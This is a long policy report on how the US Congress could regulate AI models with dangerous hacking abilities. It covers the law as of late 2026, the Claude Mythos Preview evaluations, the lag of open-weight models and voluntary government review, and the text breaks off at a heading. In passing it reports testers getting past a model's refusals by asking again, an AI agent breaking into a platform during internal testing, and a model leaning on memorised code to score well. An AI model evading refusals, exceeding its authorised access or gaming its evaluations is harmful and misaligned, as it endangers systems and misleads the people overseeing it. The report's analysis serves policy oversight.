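# How the US Congress could regulate AI models with dangerous cyber capabilities, and the question of timing

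## What Congress can do, and where federal law on AI models stands

Several companies now build general-purpose AI models that can find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them. The same skill can help defenders repair systems and intruders break into them, so a rule against the skill itself would hurt both. Congress has to decide whether to put legal duties on these companies, which duties to choose, and whether to act before many people can use the capability.

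The matter became urgent in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The White House, which had argued against AI regulation for more than a year, briefly explored a government review of the most capable models before release, then settled for a voluntary one in June. Members of Congress meanwhile wrote bills ranging from incident reports to outright bans.

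### The technical terms

"Frontier model" loosely means one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that this benchmark moves, since today's frontier model is ordinary in two years. A statute needs a firmer definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on AI oversight, uses computing power. A model counts if its training, including any later rounds that refine it, took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

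The appeal of this definition is that a developer can count operations without testing anything. But the count measures what went into a model, so a smaller model that was very good at hacking would fall below the definition's threshold. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead has the government measure a model's cyber skills directly and label it a "covered frontier model" if it passes a threshold. The benchmarking process is classified, so a company that wants to know whether its model is covered has to ask.

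A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the owner never meant to allow. It is called a zero-day vulnerability while the people who could fix it don't know about it, because they have had zero days to prepare a repair (a "patch"). An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses the flaw to break in. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and many known flaws never get a working exploit. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, lists both skills and a third, running a complex cyber operation with little human input. In this report, a dangerous cyber capability means any of these three skills. A model with all three could replace much of a skilled team.

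The last distinction is between models that developers keep on their own servers and models that anyone can download. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access, so they can refuse requests, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model or retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A capability can therefore be widely available through a guarded service or through a download, but ordering the developer to shut the model down would stop only the guarded service.

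### Statutes, regulations, orders and agreements

A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs, or that two-thirds of each chamber pass over a veto. It can bind private companies, set penalties and override state law. Only a later statute can repeal it, though a court can strike it down if it violates the Constitution.

Agencies write regulations, but only within the power that a statute gives them. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. The Under Secretary would follow the usual federal procedure of publishing a draft, taking public comments and explaining the final choice. An agency can later change a regulation by repeating that procedure. Congress can override a regulation, and a court can void one that exceeds the statute.

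How much discretion a statute gives regulators matters because AI changes quickly. The same bill would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation, but not lower it. If models trained with less computation than that developed dangerous hacking skills, which is plausible, Congress would have to amend the act to cover them.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the agencies. It relies on powers already granted by the Constitution or existing statutes, and it can't create a new duty for private companies without such a power. Any president can revoke it in a day. President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trump's June 2026 order expressly bars reading its section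 on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, and it gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

State law is another limit on executive power. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate those laws himself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows that argument through a year of such attempts. Butler is an advocate, but the task force's reliance on lawsuits somewhat supports his argument.

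Agencies can set up a voluntary agreement with a company in weeks, without a vote. The agreement binds the company only to what it has consented to, and either side can usually withdraw. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

### The agencies

The Commerce Department has the largest role in most of the proposals. It sets technical standards through its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and controls exports of sensitive technology. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release, according to CSIS, but it has no legal power to demand a model from anyone.

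The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It knows more about offensive hacking than any civilian agency, and under the June order its director decides which models count as covered. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks. It can issue binding directives to other civilian agencies, but it mostly provides advice and shares warnings when working with hospitals, banks and utilities.

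### The tools, and the moment each one acts

Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) reported that members of both parties at a December 2025 House hearing on AI and cybersecurity were still unsure how regulation of AI threats would work. One subcommittee chair called the hearing an "exploratory exercise" for the many members who were not experts. A year later, the bills cover nearly every tool a legislature has.

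| Tool | What a law would do | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Funding and testing capacity | Pay for the staff, computers and test methods an agency needs to examine models itself. | At any stage; it puts no duty on developers |
| Disclosure | Make developers publish how they assess and limit severe risks. | From training onward, mostly around release |
| Incident reporting | Make developers tell an agency, by a deadline, about events such as stolen weights or loss of control. | After something goes wrong, in internal use or after release |
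| Audits | Make developers hire an outside examiner to check whether they follow their safety rules, or whether the rules are good enough. | On a schedule, often yearly |
| Mandatory pre-release testing | Make developers submit a model for examination before outsiders can use it. | Between training and release |
| Approval or licensing | Bar release until an agency consents. A stricter version would also require a license to train. | At release, or before training |
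| Emergency orders | Let an official suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent danger. | During training, internal use or release, depending on the wording |
| Liability | Let victims or the government sue a developer or operator. | After harm, though the prospect of a lawsuit can change earlier decisions |
| Prohibition | Forbid the building or release of models with listed abilities. | Before training or before release |

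A law can require a company to test a model but still let the company release it after a bad result. Requiring approval would give the government a veto over the release. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a power of this kind, along with a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

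Both tools depend on another entry in the table, the government's capacity to test models. A government that can't test a model competently has little basis for approving or refusing it. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, one 2026 draft bill would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, move it out of NIST, and give it a role closer to a regulator's.

Most bills combine several tools. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the FRONTIER Act as combining incident reports, independent audits, continuing safety assessments and an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce. It also covers two bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, and a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced development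 until a new agency exists. Their definition of superintelligence includes the capacity to get into secured systems without authorization, so this proposal also partly concerns cyber capabilities.

The column on timing matters because a developer often uses a new model internally for weeks or months before selling it, and a tool that acts only at release does nothing in that period. The AI agent that broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026 came out of an internal OpenAI test and used a model the company had not released. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but his bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act extends to development and internal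 use.

### The law in early December 2026

No federal statute appears to impose safety duties on the developers of frontier models, though the evidence for this comes from several partial checks. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted some narrow AI provisions but no law granting broad powers to regulate AI. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list that runs to 3 August 2026, shows one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent. Crowell & Moring still treated every frontier safety measure as a proposal on 18 November. On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described states as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation".

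The next day, President Trump signed a bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, reported that it requires new data centers to plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or build their own supply. This requirement affects the AI industry's power bills but doesn't regulate what a model can do.

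Existing law covers part of the problem. Hacking is a federal crime whether or not the hacker uses AI, and the June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize such prosecutions. But prosecution applies to the person who misuses a model, and only after the fact. The administration also used export controls in June to restrict access to two Anthropic models, so the executive has some coercive power without a new statute.

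States have gone further than Congress. California and New York have enacted laws on frontier models, and Illinois has approved another. CSIS finds that all three require developers to assess severe risks, take measures against them and publish a safety framework. Only the Illinois law requires outside evaluation. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk, which leaves a company free to publish and follow a weak framework.

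The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027 could still have changed the federal position before the end of the year. Members often attach unrelated measures to this annual defense policy bill because it nearly always passes. The House version, which passed by 219 to 206 on 22 July, includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department's own systems, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* describes a Senate plan for the department's use of AI agents, which is also an internal matter.

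Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that leaders of both chambers also agreed in the final negotiations to attach three bills restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that the last committee chairman whose consent they needed gave it on 3 December. Those bills would bind companies that sell hardware. Nothing in the reporting points to a safety duty for model developers, but the negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so they could still have added one.

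By then voters had already elected a new Congress, while the old one was still finishing the work. The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. President Trump remains in office, and Democrats alone lack the two-thirds needed to override his veto. The new Congress, the 120th, begins its term at noon on 3 January 2027 under the Twentieth Amendment. Any bill the old Congress has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

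## Claude Mythos Preview and how fast its hacking ability spread

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its cyber skills to how well it writes and reasons about code. Other developers were also trying to make their models better at coding, so those models were likely to end up with the same cyber skills, whether or not the developers wanted that.

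### What Anthropic claimed

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company used Claude Mythos Preview for a few weeks to look for zero-day vulnerabilities and found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three examples that maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the third, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

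Outsiders can examine these three cases because the software and its repairs are public. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Once the company releases the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text existed in April. This avoids giving attackers a list of unrepaired flaws, but outsiders can't judge how serious those flaws are until the documents come out. Anthropic also claimed more broadly that AI models can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. This was the company's own judgment, made when it was about to sell the model to partners.

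### What outside testers found

The most detailed outside tests came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag, in which the model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

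Each of those tasks tests only one skill, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

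AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that this checkpoint completed the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That network is built around industrial equipment, and the April version had got stuck among its ordinary computers. So Anthropic had made the model noticeably better at hacking without announcing a new one, and AISI's first results were out of date within weeks.

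The simulations leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. They have no human defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The testers also tell the model to attack, give it a way in, and deliberately leave a route to full control, which a real network might not have. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The result is still worrying, because many real organizations have small, weakly defended networks.

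AISI also estimated how fast models were improving, by measuring the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but it's hard to know by how much, because the test had few tasks they couldn't solve. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

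In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compiled the public evidence from about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found a major advance in exploit development. The outside evidence supports Anthropic's main claim that the model was a large step up. It doesn't confirm the figure of thousands of zero-days, which is still based mostly on Anthropic's own statements.

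### Access for vetted partners

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders the model first so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. Eleven outside organizations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organizations to help fix the flaws that the model finds.

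Anthropic warned in its announcement that capabilities like Mythos Preview's would soon spread, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, the company expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to 12 months.

OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives approved security users capabilities it withholds from everyone else. SC Media reported in the summer that the strongest defensive features of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were available only through the program, and that the model had surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. In November OpenAI limited another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown high-severity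 flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

Vetted access has also become less exclusive. On 6 October Anthropic launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access and is open to applications from security teams. Six months earlier, the company had limited access to around fifty chosen organizations. It said the Glasswing members would move into the new program. There was also a report of unauthorized access to Mythos. How serious such a breach is depends mostly on whether the intruder only used the model on the developer's servers or copied its weights.

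### Public services with safeguards

OpenAI released a comparable model, GPT-5.5, to the public in April, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to mythos.one, a personal site that collects Anthropic's public statements, Fable 5 routes high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A companion model, Mythos 5, removes some of those safeguards for trusted partners. Fable 5 has been publicly available since its release, except during a suspension under export controls, which the government later lifted.

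By the summer, completing the simulated attack was no longer unusual. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, noted in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that four publicly released closed models had done it, the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts.

For those scores, the testers switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. The public versions have the safeguards on, so the scores don't reflect what an ordinary customer gets. They show what the models can do if the safeguards fail, but not how often that happens.

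### Open weights

The leading open-weight models of 2026 came mainly from Chinese companies. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in the spring, and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was out by September, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in early November.

Safeguards on these models did little to stop the government testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits even with its safeguards.

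At the advertised rates, a full 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a cheap model can afford many failures, provided the target doesn't notice them. But V4-Pro is the weaker of the two open models on that network.

People who worked with GLM-5.2 disagreed about how close it was to Mythos Preview. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had closed the gap. The security company Semgrep found some evidence for this view when it tested how well models detect a common web flaw, in which an application fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a record. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms, against 37% for the best Claude model in the test, and it cost about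 17 cents per flaw found.

But Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that Mythos's real strength, rather than detection, was turning a suspicion into a working exploit at scale, and that "Nothing open-weight is close to that." Aspen Digital quotes XBOW, a company that sells automated break-in tests, as saying that GLM-5.2 is not the next Mythos but would have been if it had come out half a year earlier. Dennison's distinction explains much of the disagreement, because a model can match Mythos at finding one class of flaw and still be far behind at exploiting flaws in general.

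### How far open models lag

AISI estimated the lag by finding the earlier closed model that each open model roughly equaled, then counting the months between the two releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. These results give the range of 4 to 7 months that AISI published in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

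Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, most of them unrelated to hacking. Using a version of the index that covers only cyber skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3, the best open model, lags by six to seven months. Open models therefore seem to be further behind on hacking than in general ability. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, puts China's lag at seven to eight months, but this is a slightly different measure because some Chinese models may be closed and some American ones open.

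The shortest estimates come from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models. He measures the time between the release of an open model's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a fixed index of general ability. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work, most lags fall between two and six months. This method ignores models that developers withhold from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so it will make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Even a public release date is a late starting point for measuring the lag, since a model may already be in use by then. Some Glasswing partners, for example, had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it.

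### Whether an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by December 2026

Four to eight months after 7 April is early August to early December. If the past lags held, an open model should have caught up with Mythos Preview by now. AISI warned against this inference. It had measured the lag against models from February 2026 and earlier, and it said the result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

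The best direct comparison is the July test of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI, because it used the same simulated network and token budget.

| Model | Weights | Complete attacks | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | None | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Closed | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
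| GLM-5.2 | Open | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open (planned for late July) | 1 of 10 | 17 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between one success and three could easily be luck. The average number of steps is better evidence. By that measure, Kimi K3 was still behind the first Mythos Preview but well ahead of GLM-5.2 from a month earlier.

The gap in exploit writing was much larger. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records how far it gets toward a complete exploit. The last stage is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never reached this stage, while the most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. That average includes models other than Mythos Preview, so it doesn't give the exact gap between Mythos Preview and Kimi K3. Still,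 the result suggests that Kimi K3 lacked the ability that had made Mythos Preview stand out.

GLM-5.3 is harder to compare with Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based partly on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The article gives no score for Mythos Preview on the same attacks.

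Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful attempts Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed, which is much easier than finding a flaw nobody has seen. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, which casts doubt on scores of this kind generally. As a rough cross-check, counting Epoch's lag of six to seven months back from September, when GLM-5.3 was already out, gives February or March, just before Mythos Preview.

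The strongest open model on Raschka's index on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its general score equaled that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released only 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro may not match a model from April at hacking. The earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on general ability by the same method, yet it couldn't produce one complete exploit in the government test.

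Events outside the laboratory don't answer the question either. In October so many critical vulnerabilities were disclosed that people began calling it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialize. His best guess was that more people and money were going into finding and patching flaws. The surge in disclosures fits that explanation but doesn't show whether the finders used open or closed models.

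No published test appears to show whether any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by early December 2026. Kimi K3 had not matched it in July. A newer open-weight model may well have reached the April version's level on the simulated network since then, given how much Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2. There is less reason to think one has caught up in writing exploits, where Kimi K3 was furthest behind.

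## Voluntary commitments and voluntary government review

Federal officials have mostly seen the strongest closed models before release because the developers agreed to show them. Under this arrangement, the government has run dozens of tests, and at least one major release has been delayed. Companies participate both because it helps them and because they worry about how the government would treat them if they refused.

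### From the 2023 promises to the testing agreements

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Crowell & Moring (2023) described safety, security and trust as the principles behind them. The companies promised to test their systems before release, and the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* specified that independent experts would do part of the testing. The commitments carried no penalty for breaking them. Companies' later records were uneven, and especially weak on protecting model weights. This weakness is serious for models with dangerous cyber capabilities, because a thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards.

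In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let the institute that became CAISI test major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't include every frontier developer.

On 5 May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let the US government test their AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements to match the priorities of President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Tom's Hardware described the five companies as all the major American frontier labs, but Meta was not among them.

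CAISI has done much the same work under two administrations. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025, he presented the change as a move away from regulation, but it still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its position is fragile because no statute establishes it. In spring 2026 the administration pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to his former employer, Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

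### The May draft and the June order

By early May the White House was considering stronger measures than these agreements. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the options for an executive order included a formal government review of all new models. Some officials preferred to give the government first access to models without the power to block their release.

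A draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review each model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports that an early version would have made the review mandatory. Industry representatives argued that 90 days would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Trump pulled the draft in May, citing the length of the review among other concerns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

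Under the text in the Federal Register, the agencies first build the classified tests and choose a threshold. A developer can then ask whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then work together to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

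The order counts the 30 days back from the date when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. For a rollout like Project Glasswing, the 30 days would come before the first outside companies got the model, and public release might follow months later or never.

This gives officials an earlier look, which is useful if they want to repair their own systems first. But the order doesn't provide for a second look when the developer releases the model to the public or improves it before then. That could matter because, within weeks, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview did noticeably better on AISI's simulated attacks.

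The order also gives no express purpose for the 30 days, as the law and policy site Just Security points out, though press coverage suggests that officials would use the time to find and fix vulnerabilities. The order gives officials no power to block a release after a bad result or to make the developer change the model.

The clause ruling out mandatory licensing limits what officials can do with the order, but it doesn't cancel any power that an older statute gives them.

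The order also directs the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, by 2 July. It would coordinate searches for software flaws so that teams don't interfere with each other, check that reported flaws are real, and help decide which to repair first and how to distribute the patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would join voluntarily.

The clearinghouse is more useful than the review in one respect, because a patched flaw is harder for any attacker to exploit, whether they use a closed American model or an open Chinese one. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) noted in July that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027. The CRS also warned that a federal store of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could become a target.

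### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to finish the tests and the voluntary framework. According to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026), the White House said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials reviewed the final version with a larger group of companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present and reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft. The White House hasn't released a signed list of participants, which would be stronger evidence than attendance and reported agreement.

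It hadn't released the framework either as of 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Outsiders know about it mostly from unnamed people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of the last two conditions. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to public release. A mix of administration officials, rather than one office, would run the review.

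If that account is right, the framework departs from the order, which judges models by how well they can hack. An open-weight model could meet the order's test and still fall outside the framework. The framework reportedly also includes a statement that it doesn't restrict open models after their release. Including open-weight models might not achieve much anyway. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

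During the 30 days, the model would reportedly be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models." Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, this detail could be important, because the framework would restrict internal use of an unreleased model, an issue most governance proposals have neglected. The word could also mean government employees, since the order asks for protection against insider risk while the government has access. People outside the process can't tell which is meant without the text.

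The secrecy has drawn complaints from people who usually disagree. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, wrote: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency that people can question. Fortune (2026) reported that five Democratic senators wrote to the administration asking for details of what they called its "unpredictable approach".

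Smaller developers also worry that customers may prefer a model that seems to have government approval. A company outside the briefings can't easily tell whether it could get the same treatment, and Semafor noted that it might have to decide whether to opt in without having seen the framework.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework. Tech Policy Press suggests officials could keep the detailed tests classified and publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review. That would address most of the smaller companies' complaint while doing little to weaken security.

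### What happened when the government asked

The clearest case of cooperation came before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to everyone on 26 June. Instead it started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were, which it said it did at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman introduced the change publicly with the words "Bad news". *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July, twelve days after the planned date.

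OpenAI made a real concession by delaying a major product when no published rule required it to. It is hard to know why it did so. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI must have concluded it could face similar treatment, so the scheme is voluntary in name only. The group is a critic of the administration, and it can't show what OpenAI would have done without the Anthropic case. But the case very likely influenced OpenAI's decision.

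Other observers reached similar conclusions. Mondaq's legal analysis *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) predicted that reputational risk and the prospect of national security scrutiny could make participation close to mandatory. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration technology adviser, complained to Politico, in remarks relayed by PYMNTS, about an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that a government role in choosing early users could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

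OpenAI later submitted GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated at its own "critical" level of cyber capability. Altman said the review wasn't mandatory, "but we of course did it." He called the process productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The administration hasn't publicly explained how it conducts these reviews. Without some account of the results, outsiders can't tell whether the reviews led OpenAI to fix anything.

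### The September accord

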